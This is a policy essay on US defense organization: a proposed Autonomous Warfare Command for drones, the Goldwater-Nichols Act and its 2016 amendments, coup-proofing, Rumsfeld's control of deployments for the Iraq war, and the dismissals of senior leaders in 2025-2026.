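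Each service will also set up a component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Southern Command had already created a body with the same name in April 2026, but *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (U.S. Southern Command, 2026) describes that body as a headquarters that supports Southern Command's own work.

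### What the Senate bill would allow

Section 917 of the Senate bill predates Hegseth's speech and gives the command a different name, Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, but it is still the most detailed public account of what service-like authorities over drones could mean. Under the section, the President "may" establish the command but does not have to, although Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the proposal as a mandate.

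Its commander would be responsible for training, doctrine, making different services' systems work together, and any other functions the Secretary assigned. He would have a separate major force program, like the one Congress created for special operations. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each have to provide a component with its own career paths and promotion tracks for specialists in autonomous systems. He would not be responsible for space systems, autonomous cyber tools or nuclear communications.

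The buying powers are narrower than Hegseth's language suggests. The Secretary could let the commander buy limited quantities for experiments, prototypes and first use in the field, at up to $20 million per contract. The commander could also buy systems from a catalog with fixed prices and terms, but only after a service had listed them there. The section sets no dollar limit on catalog purchases, so they could become the command's main source of drones.

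Other commanders would normally use the systems in operations. The new commander could not control forces in another command's area unless that area's commander handed over control or the Secretary of Defense directed it. He would set up and fund smaller commands that worked under the regional commanders.

Suppose Pacific Command needed 2,000 small drone boats to watch a strait. The new command could set the requirement, buy boats already in the Navy's catalog and work with the Navy's component to prepare the crews. The head of Pacific Command would direct the boats' patrols. The officer leading the drone unit in the Pacific would take operational orders from Pacific Command and rely on the new command for money, much as a service component commander today relies on a service.

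### If Congress does not legislate

Congress may not pass these provisions in time. On July 14 a Senate motion to move ahead with the bill failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), because it needed 60 votes. Cancian's *Reshaping Defense* (2026) notes that some of the initiatives Hegseth announced have support from both parties, but that all face a long process.

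On November 30 West and Strasiser sent senior officials a one-page memorandum with nearer deadlines, which Vincent obtained:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send instructions to the joint force and tell the services to create career fields for robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress about buying powers and service-like authorities |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate the first commander |
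| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

West and Strasiser added that without legislation the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." He can delegate a good deal, including contracting authority and some of the services' responsibility for supporting forces. The President can also create the command without a vote in Congress.

But the Secretary probably could not reproduce the Senate's plan in full, because Congress sets the services' main functions and their appropriations by law. The commander would also be in a weaker position than the head of Special Operations Command, whose powers are in a statute that he can cite in a dispute with the Secretary. The Secretary could withdraw delegated powers whenever he changed his mind. Building the command this way would take power from the services and leave it under the Secretary's personal control.

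Money is harder to obtain without Congress. For fiscal year 2027, the department requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $226 million. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports that nearly all the new money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the money to start the command is also to come from such a bill, whose passage is in doubt.

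Senate appropriators have also shown little enthusiasm for paying for drones this way. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports more spending on drones and defenses against them, but favors steady annual increases over "one-time infusions of cash alone". A command that has to maintain equipment and pay for training every year would also have good reason to prefer steady funding.

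### The case for the command

Committee staff argue that buying drones was only part of Replicator's problem, because someone also had to train units to use them, maintain them and deliver them to combatant commanders in a usable form. Each service has developed drones for its own needs, so the systems may not work together. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee, said the command would standardize how the whole military uses drones.

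The other main argument draws on the war in Ukraine. In his Quantico speech, Hegseth said the war's lesson was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that any one type of drone wins wars. That lesson supports close contact between soldiers and engineers more clearly than it supports another four-star headquarters. *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that retired General David Petraeus praised the new command but urged the country to prepare faster for autonomous war.

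Arnold Punaro, a retired Marine general who worked for Nunn in the Senate, compares the choice with the one Congress faced in 1986. Punaro (2026) writes in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command*, an article for RealClearWire, that the technology has changed but the underlying question is still how the department should organize a capability that has become central to how the country fights.

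The comparison with special operations works best for careers and training, since a service may buy many drones and still give its best jobs to pilots and ship captains. The comparison works less well for money, because special operations forces were small in 1986 and the services wanted to spend less on them, while the department's 2027 request for drones and defenses against them approaches $74 billion. Special operations forces were also a distinct group of units with their own missions. Infantry, submarines and fighter squadrons may all use drones for ordinary work, so it is much harder to say where the new command's responsibility would end.

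### The case against it

Critics emphasize that last difference. In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute said that many robotic systems will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, and that each service should distribute them down to its lowest levels. The Quincy Institute publishes the magazine and generally favors a smaller US military role abroad, so the magazine tends to choose skeptical experts. But Carr's point does not depend on that view. A headquarters that sets requirements for the whole military could slow down the units closest to the problem.

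The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026) makes a similar objection from a very different position. The association supports a larger Air Force and wants developers of uncrewed aircraft to work with developers of other aircraft. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general at its Mitchell Institute, warned of a "new seam in command and control" between autonomous systems and the commander responsible for the battle.

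Section 917 partly addresses Deptula's objection by leaving control of operations with the regional commanders. His objection is stronger on priorities. If Pacific Command wanted drone boats and Central Command wanted aircraft to stop incoming drones, the new commander would influence what each received. Both commands would have to make their case to another four-star officer as well as to the services.

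Other critics worry about cost. Hegseth has promised to cut the number of four-star officers, and Justin Logan of the Cato Institute told Responsible Statecraft that another four-star headquarters "flies in the face of that". Logan also expects the command to act as a sales team for autonomous systems. A command whose budget depends on drones has much less reason to compare them with crewed aircraft than a service that buys both.

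The committee's staff told reporters that the command should first bring the work together and later return the job of generating drone forces to the services. The department has closed a four-star headquarters before, Joint Forces Command, but section 917 sets no date or test for the handover. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, doubts that closing the headquarters would be enough, because its functions and staff would tend to move elsewhere.

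### What faster decisions cost

| | Special Operations Command | Cyber Command | Autonomous Warfare Command, on the Senate's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | Its own budget category; services pay people and buy common equipment | Its own budget for cyber teams; services pay military salaries | Its own budget category; services provide people |
| Who buys | The command, for equipment only its forces use | The command, for its teams' cyber tools | The command, for small first purchases and catalog items; services for most other systems |
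| Who trains | Services first, then the command | Services first, with a growing role for the command | Service components, under the command's doctrine and joint training |
| Who commands operations | Usually a regional commander | Often Cyber Command itself | Usually another combatant commander |
| Which civilian supervises | An assistant secretary with a role like a service secretary's | An assistant secretary for cyber policy; the Senate bill would add an under secretary | Nobody below the Secretary of Defense |

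All three arrangements save time by removing a negotiation. Special Operations Command does not have to persuade the Air Force that a transport plane needs a cannon, and Cyber Command does not have to wait for four services to agree on the same software. This is valuable when the services have neglected a type of force or when equipment goes out of date within months.

The negotiation also gave someone outside the command a reason to question it closely. This outside check on the supply of people remains strongest at Cyber Command, which has also had the most trouble getting trained people. Special Operations Command has removed more of the check on equipment, and GAO found its order for 75 planes unjustified.

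The Senate's plan would go further by having the new commander help decide what drones should do, buy some of them, and judge whether they worked well enough in operational tests. The Pentagon's independent testing director would keep authority over programs on that office's oversight list, but many cheap drone programs would probably be too small to be listed. For those programs, a commander who had publicly promised a new drone by a certain date would also judge whether the drone he bought worked well enough.

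The new command would also start without a civilian in the role that Congress gave the assistant secretary for special operations. Section 917 requires annual reports to Congress for several years, which would help members notice problems after the fact but would not give a civilian the authority to reject a purchase. For special operations, Congress waited thirty years before putting a civilian between the commander and the Secretary, and that official's office was still short of staff and written policies years later. Congress could add a similar official to section 917 before the new command starts buying drones.

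## How the Act was judged and amended after thirty years

The 2016 law that gave special operations a stronger civilian supervisor also revised many parts of the Goldwater-Nichols Act. By then, officials and scholars had spent thirty years arguing about how well the Act had met its aims. Most thought it had improved command in the field but were less satisfied with how the Pentagon planned, bought weapons and managed itself.

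### Verdicts on the Act's own aims

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Clout for the CINCs* (1988) judged that the Chairman and the combatant commanders, then called CINCs, had already gained the influence Congress intended. In *Missing the Point* (1988), a Cato Institute paper, the defense analyst David Isenberg doubted that this would matter much. He expected some short-term improvements, such as a clearer job for the Chairman. But he thought the main problem of US defense policy was a growing mismatch between the country's foreign policy goals and its resources, which no reform of the Joint Chiefs could fix.

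Congress had never promised that reorganizing the department would fix that mismatch. But it had asked for more attention to strategy and more efficient use of resources, and the Act was later rated poorly on both.

Locher graded the Act in a talk at the Naval War College in May 2001. He counted nine aims instead of eight because he split the last one, on military operations and management, in two. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy, a think tank that promotes sea power, reviewed the same nine in *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?* (2024) but didn't give letter grades.

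| Aim | Locher, 2001 | Wills, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen civilian authority | B-minus: Secretaries rarely used their full powers | Congress should reassert its own control |
| Improve military advice | A: the Chairman no longer needs the chiefs' agreement | Unclear, and a single main adviser narrows what the President hears |
| Give commanders clear responsibility | A: the chain of command is short | Probably better, but did not bring victory in Afghanistan or Iraq |
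| Give commanders matching authority | A: they have a normal commander's powers | Suits regional threats better than rivalry between great powers |
| Improve strategy and contingency planning | C: plans are better, but strategies cling to the past | Poor, as in the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan |
| Use resources efficiently | D: the services kept buying Cold War systems | Larger budgets buy fewer weapons, and later |
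| Manage joint officers better | C-plus: officers improved, but the department had no plan for them | Officers get less time to lead in their own service |
| Make operations more effective | A: a run of successes | Short-term successes, but no test against an equal opponent |
| Improve management | D: too many staffs with blurred duties | More bureaucracy, and buying weapons is no easier |

Locher gave his As for military advice, command and operations, and his Ds for resources and management, which are mostly the work of the force providers and the Secretary's staff.

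He spoke four months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the wars that followed make some of his high grades harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* summarizes a National Defense University study of those wars, which found that the military did not give President George W. Bush a range of options for Iraq in 2006 until he insisted, and did not give President Obama one for Afghanistan in 2009. That finding is direct evidence against an A for military advice. The outcomes of the two wars are weaker evidence against the Act, because a clear chain of command cannot make unachievable goals achievable.

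### What the Senate heard in 2015

In the fall of 2015, Senator John McCain's Armed Services Committee held a series of hearings on defense reform, including one on the Act itself on November 10, whose transcript was published as *30 Years of Goldwater-Nichols Reform* (2016). McCain said that defense spending was nearly the same as thirty years earlier after inflation, but that the number of ships had fallen by 53 percent, combat air squadrons by 63 percent and combat brigades by 35 percent. He said that more of the money and people now went to overhead. His comparison overstates the decline in military capability, since a modern ship or aircraft can do much more than an older one, and the Act is only one possible cause of the overhead.

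John Hamre explained how the Act had helped the staffs grow. Officers needed a joint job to become generals or admirals. Since 1990 the military had cut fighting units more than it had cut officers, so personnel managers needed large headquarters to supply enough joint jobs. Those headquarters then demanded more coordination from everyone else. Hamre still supported the joint-duty rule in general, which makes his criticism more persuasive.

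Jim Thomas, a former Pentagon planner, blamed slow decisions on how the Act had divided authority. In his view, it left the department's main figures "just short of being able to decide anything alone", so they looked for compromises everyone could accept.

The Secretary of Defense is an exception to Thomas's description, because the Secretary can lawfully settle almost any of these disputes alone. But a Secretary has time for only a few of them, and even Robert Gates had to go around the normal process to get mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq. Dividing authority below the Secretary limited what each officer could do, but it also caused delays.

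McCain and Thomas also worried about threats that cross the boundaries between regional commands. Thomas said many people treated China as Pacific Command's problem and Russia as European Command's, though both needed a global approach. No military leader could set priorities for every region the way General George Marshall had in the Second World War, with a plan to win in Europe and hold in the Pacific.

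Locher thought the Pentagon's worst organizational fault was dividing headquarters work by function, such as personnel or intelligence, instead of by mission. Budget planning, for example, passed from the policy staff to the program analysts and then to the comptroller, and each office could add its own compromises. He warned the senators that cutting staff would save money but would not make these offices cooperate.

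### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, which President Obama signed on December 23, 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2017) compares the final law with what each chamber and the Pentagon had proposed.

To deal with threats that cross regions, Congress told the Chairman to advise the President and the Secretary on current operations, and to advise the Secretary on moving forces between commands. The Pentagon had wanted the Secretary to be able to delegate some decisions about moving forces. The Senate committee's bill would have let the Chairman reallocate scarce forces for short periods, but the final law gave the Chairman only an advisory role. The Chairman was already advising the Secretary on requests for forces, so the provision probably changed little about who decides.

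The problem persisted despite the law. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jahara Matisek and James Micciche argued that dividing commands by region still rewarded each one for looking after its own area. Three commands share responsibility for the Arctic, for example. Matisek and Micciche proposed keeping the regional commands but adding teams that would each coordinate the response to one threat, such as China, worldwide.

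Congress also lengthened the Chairman's term from two years to four, starting in 2019. The House committee had wanted a term that would carry a Chairman from one administration into the next. General Milley served under two Presidents, but President Trump fired General Brown less than halfway through his four-year term.

Critics found the Quadrennial Defense Review, then the department's main strategy document, slow and unfocused. Congress replaced it with a National Defense Strategy, in which the Secretary must set priorities among missions and threats. The first, in 2018, put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. The Mitchell Institute (2025), a think tank affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, argues that the 2018 strategy still failed to produce the changes the military needed.

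The Pentagon complained that the three-year minimum for joint duty tours kept some good officers from competing for commands. It also wanted more kinds of experience to count as joint duty, since an officer who led a joint disaster-relief mission might get no credit while a staff officer at a combatant command did. Congress cut the minimum to two years and revised the definition of joint work. Shorter tours let more officers pass through each job, which should reduce the pressure to create extra posts. But they give officers less time to learn the work, and before 1986 Congress had seen short joint tours as part of the problem.

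The Senate committee proposed cutting four-star posts from 41 to 27 and the number of other generals and admirals by a quarter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The final law ordered a cut of 110 generals and admirals by the end of 2022. It limited the Office of the Secretary of Defense to 3,767 people. It also lowered the number of generals or admirals on the Army and Navy headquarters staffs from 67 to 50 each, and on the Air Force's from 60 to 45.

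These limits could cut a staff but leave it with the same amount of work. The Congressional Research Service had pointed out that most offices perform tasks that Congress or senior leaders once considered critical. The Joint Staff had grown to about 4,000 people partly because it took over work from Joint Forces Command. The debate continued after the limits, and by September 2026 Eliason was reporting that the Pentagon was again considering having fewer generals and fewer combatant commands.

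To address the fault Locher had described, Congress required the Secretary by law to form cross-functional teams, in which people from different offices work on a shared problem, and to write a strategy for getting the offices to cooperate. The department began slowly. Its first team, in 2017, dealt with background checks for security clearances, and in early 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that the department had still not met several of the law's requirements.

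Congress also broke up the office that oversaw major weapons programs. Locher had testified that the office's large staff and many efforts had not improved results. In February 2018, one under secretary took charge of research and engineering, and another took charge of acquisition and sustainment. The split gave new technology a senior advocate, but Secretary Hegseth still found weapons buying too slow and ordered another overhaul in 2025.

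The clearest gain for the force providers came when Congress relaxed the rule on assigning forces instead of enforcing it. Locher had complained that since Joint Forces Command closed in 2011, the services had kept at home combat forces that the 1986 Act required them to assign to combatant commands.

### The ideas Congress dropped

Thomas wanted to replace the Joint Staff with a general staff. Officers would compete to join it mid-career through exams, interviews and war games. Those selected would stay for the rest of their careers, and only the head of the general staff would control their promotions, so they would have no reason to favor their old services. The general staff would also act for the Secretary in choosing between the commanders' competing demands.

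Thomas admitted that a general staff might concentrate power in the military or hide alternatives from civilians. He would have guarded against this by requiring it to offer several options and by preserving ways for other officers to dissent. The Pentagon's reviewers replied that a general staff would quickly become a new bureaucracy, less responsive to the fighting forces than the Joint Staff. Nearly all the current and former leaders they interviewed agreed, though most of them had succeeded under the existing system. The reviewers also opposed putting the Chairman in the chain of command.

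Other experts proposed merging European Command with Africa Command, and Northern Command with Southern Command. The Defense Department's reviewers answered that European Command had lacked the capacity to handle Africa's problems before 2007, and that Latin American countries would take a merger as a sign of neglect. These were partly judgments about foreign policy, which a later administration could weigh differently. In 2025, department officials drafted a plan to put each pair under a single headquarters.

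Hamre and Thomas had testified that temporary task forces now did most of the fighting, while the regional commands supported them. The Senate committee's bill called for one command to try organizing its forces into joint task forces instead of service components. The Pentagon objected to taking the commands out of warfighting, because no task force could operate without their planning, supplies and communications. The final law ordered only studies of how the commands were organized.

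The basic division between force providers and force employers survived because few people blamed it for the problems of 2015. The reformers of the 1980s could point to operational problems in Iran, Beirut and Grenada, but in 2015 Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said the military had suffered no significant operational failures in recent times. The reformers of 2015 also disagreed with each other. Experts gave the Senate more than 160 recommendations. Some wanted the Chairman to command, while others wanted service secretaries to have more say in operations. Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter supported only "practical updates".

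### Whether to return power to the services

The Mitchell Institute wants to change the division itself. Richard Andres, the lead author of its paper, and his co-authors, two retired Air Force generals including a former Chief of Staff, argue that the Act shut the service chiefs, who have to prepare for future wars, out of the chain of command. They say the combatant commanders' immediate demands then took priority over new weapons, and the Air Force became older, smaller and less ready than ever before. They want to put the service chiefs back in the chain and move authority from the Secretary's staff to the services. Even so, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* quotes Andres calling the 1986 Act "a necessary and even overdue reform".

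The critics have a strong case on readiness, since constant deployments did wear down the Navy's ships and crews. Their case is weaker on weapons, because the services still write the first draft of the budget and the regional commands have little money of their own. Gates had the opposite complaint, that the services preferred preparing for future conventional wars to equipping troops for current ones.

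Putting the service chiefs back in the chain of command would also revive an old conflict of interest. An Air Force chief who feared that a long deployment would delay a new bomber could use his place in the chain to resist the deployment. If a President made the change without Congress, the service chief would hold that place only as long as the President wanted.

Wills would keep the Act's changes to operational command but cut the Secretary's civilian staff. He wants the services to compete for programs directly before Congress, which he considers the proper source of civilian control. This view overlooks the President's role as commander in chief. But unlike most proposals to amend the Act, his would move some power out of the executive branch. It would also leave the Secretary with less help in testing the services' claims, and members of Congress might choose programs based on where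 the jobs were.

Defenders of the Act mostly cite the military's performance in war. Eliason, who edited a journal published for the Chairman, calls the Act easily the most important military reform of modern times and thinks any changes should be based on recent combat. He sees the end of the joint requirements process in 2025 as a step back toward control by the service chiefs.

In 2015 Locher suggested how to decide which powers could safely go back to the services. He would let a single service lead where it has most of the expertise, as the Navy does in hunting submarines. He thought it would be a grave error to do the same in missile defense, where forces from several services must work closely together.

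## The Secretary and the President, where both lines meet

Since 1947 Congress has moved many powers among the services, the Chairman and the combatant commands, but the President and the Secretary of Defense still direct all three.

In the 1986 Act, Congress required the Secretary to issue two sets of written guidance every year. In one, the Secretary tells the services which missions to favor in their budget proposals. In the other, which the President must approve, the Secretary tells the Chairman what forces to assume will be available for war plans. A Secretary who expects a war over Taiwan can therefore tell the Navy to buy more missiles and have Pacific Command's planners assume those missiles will be available. Nobody below the Secretary directs both the Navy's purchases and Pacific Command's planning.

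### The case for a single superior

Supporters of the Act wanted this result. John Hamre, a former Senate aide, wrote for CSIS that civilian control was their highest aim in designing it. As Truman argued in 1945, putting one civilian in charge gives the President and Congress someone to hold responsible.

A government also needs to get its decisions carried out. If officers could quietly defeat a policy they disliked, the voters' choice of President would matter much less. In *Strategy and Management in the Post-Cold War Pentagon*, the political scientist Art (1992) asked whether the Pentagon's leaders had enough control over its bureaucracies to enforce their decisions. He praised the Act for giving the Secretary and the Chairman the tools they needed, although he expected the services to go on competing.

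But Art's test measures only whether a decision takes effect, and a Secretary with good tools can carry out a foolish policy as efficiently as a sensible one.

### The case that the Act removed obstacles

Before 1986, a service that disliked an operation could demand a different plan, insist on a part for its own forces, or let it stall in committees. A service chief can still advise against an operation, report that units are not ready, and complain to Congress. But if the President, the Secretary, and one combatant commander agree, they can start an operation that every service chief considers a mistake.

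There is little evidence that the old obstacles prevented unwise wars. The services had far more influence over operations in 1965, and President Lyndon Johnson still sent ground troops to Vietnam. In Grenada, service interests may have affected who took part, but the invasion went ahead within days. The United States has used force abroad more often since 1991, but the collapse of the Soviet Union removed a much larger obstacle than the service chiefs had been.

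The Act therefore probably removed little that had restrained a President from going to war, and it did not require the President to get anyone else's agreement. It did reduce what officers could do on their own. A service chief cannot order the use of force, and a combatant commander cannot raise a larger army.

A Secretary of Defense can sometimes restrain a President. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told senior officers to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. In June 2020 Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed using active-duty troops against protesters in US cities, and President Trump did not send them in. Trump fired Esper that November, after the presidential election. Esper had no legal veto, so his resistance probably worked because firing him during a crisis, months before an election,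 would have hurt Trump politically.

### Three ways to divide military power

A country that wants to keep any one person from misusing its military can require more than one person's consent, maintain rival forces, or separate the work of building forces from the work of using them.

The German government normally needs parliament's approval before it sends troops on a foreign mission where they may have to fight, and the chancellor cannot dismiss the parliament and appoint a more agreeable one. Requiring this approval causes delay and sometimes leads to a worse decision, as happened with the Joint Chiefs' unanimous advice before 1986.

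Saudi Arabia has long had a National Guard that is separate from the regular army and a rival to it, so army officers who planned a coup would have to expect a fight. But both forces serve the king, and neither has a right to stop him from using the other.

The United States has the services provide forces and the combatant commands employ them, with both under the Secretary of Defense. An Army Chief of Staff who wanted to seize power would have great influence over soldiers' careers and equipment, but no lawful authority to order combat units into the streets. A combatant commander has that authority over his own forces, but he depends on the services to pay, supply and replace them. Either officer would need help from people outside his own organization, and any of them could report him to the Secretary.

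Germany's rule limits the leader, while Saudi Arabia's rival forces and the American split between force providers and force employers mainly limit the leader's subordinates. The American split protects well against a rebellious general, but much less against a President who wants to misuse the military, because he can lawfully give orders to both providers and employers.

### What rival forces cost

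Researchers use the term "coup-proofing" for the methods rulers use to protect themselves from their own armies. In a 1999 article, James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation described how Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia did it. Their rulers relied on family, ethnic and religious ties, built a second military force, and set several security agencies to watch the army and each other. The second force had to be loyal and strong enough to fight rebels near the capital, but it did not have to match the whole army.

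Erica De Bruin tested the method more widely in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the army with presidential guards, militarized police or militias. But army officers often resented the new force, and their resentment could provoke them into attempting a coup. An attempt was also more likely to grow into a civil war, because each side had the means to keep fighting.

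In Sudan, for example, President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as protection against his own army. In 2019 the commanders of both forces turned on him. They later fell out, and since April 2023 their forces have fought a war that has driven millions from their homes.

Rival forces can also leave a country badly defended. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge compared how armies promoted officers, trained, organized command and shared information. Rulers who feared coups tended to promote loyal officers over capable ones, restrict training and keep decisions at the top. Early in Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, Saddam Hussein did all of this, and his army fought poorly. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed the restrictions on some units, and those units fought much better. This is strong evidence that the practices mattered, because the ruler and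 the enemy stayed the same.

Saddam later returned to protecting himself. Perry, Darilek and colleagues (2015), in *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM*, a RAND history of the 2003 invasion, found that he had shaped his forces more to prevent coups than to defend the country. The Republican Guard, the regular army and several militias seemed to have no central direction, and Baghdad fell in 21 days. The Iraqis also lost because their equipment was obsolete, their morale was poor, and Saddam had not expected an invasion from the south.

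The American split avoids most of these problems. It does not require a President to keep the Army and Navy from training together, and the 1986 Act rewards officers for working outside their own service. US forces can therefore fight well without the President giving up any control over them.

### An illustration with three officials

The following numbers are invented to show the difference between needing people's consent and being able to replace those who withhold it. They do not estimate how often US officials refuse orders.

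Suppose an order takes effect only if three officials agree to it, and each independently refuses with probability 0.3. All three agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, so the order fails about two times in three.

Suppose a superior can replace anyone who refuses, up to twice in each post, and each replacement is just as likely to refuse. The order stops at a post only if three people in a row refuse, which happens with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. The order passes all three posts with probability (1 − 0.3³)³, or about 0.92. In 58 percent of all cases, it passes only because the superior removed somebody.

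The result depends heavily on how objectionable the order is:

| Chance that each person refuses | Passes with no replacements | Passes with one replacement per post | Passes with two replacements per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The power to replace people makes the most difference when officials disagree about an order. If nine out of ten would refuse it, being able to replace each official twice hardly helps to get it carried out. A strong shared belief that certain orders are wrong may therefore protect a country better than requiring another official's signature.

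The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which is unrealistic because officers have similar training and may get the same legal advice. In the extreme case, where either everyone agrees or everyone refuses, the order passes with probability 0.7, and replacing people doesn't change that probability.

It also assumes that replacements are no more willing to comply than the people they replace. A superior would normally look for someone who agrees with him. If each replacement has only a 0.1 probability of refusing, the order passes about 99 percent of the time. Officials who have watched a colleague lose his job may also be less willing to refuse.

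This calculation leaves out the serious harm that dismissals can do to a leader. In October 1973 Nixon ordered the Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, third in line, carried out the order. The public reaction was so strong that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and the House soon began considering impeachment.

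An order in the US military often depends on the agreement of fewer than three people. For example, if a destroyer is already in the Persian Gulf, Central Command can send it into action without asking the Navy. The calculation also counts every refusal the same way, although an official can block a necessary order as easily as a reckless one.

### Rumsfeld and the deployment orders

Before the invasion of Iraq, Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exercised his authority over both chains in unusual detail. He pressed General Tommy Franks of Central Command for a smaller invasion force and closely controlled which units deployed and when.

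The military had normally prepared long deployment schedules in advance and carried them out largely as written. For Iraq, the department split the deployment into separate requests for forces. According to Perry and colleagues, Rumsfeld or his deputy had to approve each package of units and could change or reject it. Rumsfeld said he needed this control to help the President keep military preparations in step with diplomacy. That was a reasonable purpose, since President George W. Bush had not publicly committed to war and a large deployment could have made war harder to avoid.

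Time's *Pentagon Warlord*, published weeks before the invasion, described Rumsfeld working through Deployment Order No. 177, a series of 10-to-20-page documents that set out which battalions, carrier groups and fighter wings would go where. He had been holding up papers at the last minute to ask why particular units were going. Retired General Norman Schwarzkopf told the magazine that Rumsfeld's control over the buildup made him nervous.

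The slow approvals hurt the reserves most, because reservists have to leave civilian jobs and mobilization follows a planned series of steps. RAND found that many reservists arrived late or in the wrong order, and that the military called up some people it never used. The Army sponsored the study and had its own quarrels with Rumsfeld, but the study also credits his process with being more agile than the traditional one.

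Rumsfeld's critics accused him of overruling the generals on the number of troops. He denied it in October 2002, according to CounterPunch (2004), a left-wing magazine, but said in the same interview that using fewer ground troops was the cornerstone of the plan. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, who as Army Chief of Staff was a force provider, publicly told the Senate that occupying Iraq might take several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the estimate two days later. Shinseki had no authority over the plan, and he retired that June at the end of his term.

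Events partly supported both sides. The small force defeated the Iraqi army quickly, but it had too little infantry to keep order when the government collapsed. Rumsfeld then canceled the deployment of about 50,000 more combat troops, whom Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the ground commander, had counted on for security. Franks, the senior force employer, was ordering reductions at about the same time, so he was not resisting the Secretary. According to RAND, the planners had never seriously discussed how many troops they would need to secure the peace.

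In 2003 the subordinates needed Rumsfeld's agreement, the reverse of the three-official illustration, in which the leader needs his subordinates to agree. The Army could not send a unit, and Franks could not receive one, until Rumsfeld had signed. He could easily hold forces back, and nobody in either chain could make him send more.

Rumsfeld kept the same control after the invasion. In a memorandum of September 15, 2003, he wrote that no service or commander should announce troop rotations or mobilizations until the proposal had gone through the Joint Staff, his personnel chief and "me personally" (Rumsfeld 2003). He sent copies to the service secretaries, the service chiefs and the combatant commanders.

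Congress had authorized the war in October 2002, so Rumsfeld was not using this power to evade the legislature. The case shows how much one Secretary can decide about a war that the elected branches have already approved. It also weakens the claim that dividing the work guarantees a second opinion, since the people in charge could ignore the one Shinseki gave.

### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

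President Trump and Secretary Hegseth have removed leaders from both chains. At least 20 generals, admirals and civilian leaders had been fired or had left under Hegseth by the time of CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. Scribner (2026), in *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth*, and Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, give longer accounts of individual cases, including these:

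| Leader | Post | Role | How the leader left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Franchetti | Chief of Naval Operations | Force provider | Hegseth fired her in February 2025 |
| David Allvin | Air Force Chief of Staff | Force provider | Announced an early retirement in August 2025, halfway through his term |
| Randy George | Army Chief of Staff | Force provider | Hegseth told him to retire in April 2026 |
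| John Phelan | Secretary of the Navy | Force provider | Hegseth fired him in April 2026, according to Scribner |
| Timothy Haugh | Head of Cyber Command | Force employer | Trump fired him in April 2025 |
| Alvin Holsey | Head of Southern Command | Force employer | Hegseth announced his early retirement in October 2025 |
| Christopher Donahue | Head of US Army Europe and Africa | Service component | Left in 2026 after Hegseth opposed extending his career |
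| Brett Sylvia | Chief planner on the Joint Staff | Adviser | Hegseth fired him in October 2026 |

The reasons vary, and the government has not explained several of the removals. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) reports that Sylvia lost his job over accusations that he leaked secrets. If the accusations are true, almost any Secretary would have removed him. No public evidence shows that George or Franchetti refused an order.

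Earlier leaders used the same power for good reasons. In 1951 Truman fired General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy of keeping the Korean War limited. If Truman had lacked that power, the general with the most troops could have decided how large the war would be. In 2008 Secretary Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff after the service mishandled nuclear weapons.

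George's case shows most clearly how replacement works. Hegseth asked him to leave on April 2, 2026, five weeks into the war with Iran. The Senate had confirmed George in 2023 for a term that would normally have lasted until 2027 (Washington Examiner, *Hegseth removes Army chief of staff Gen. Randy George*, 2026), but it had no vote on his removal. A Pentagon official said the department wanted a leader aligned with Trump's and Hegseth's vision for the Army (Army Times, *Hegseth asks Army's top general to retire immediately as Iran war rages*, 2026).

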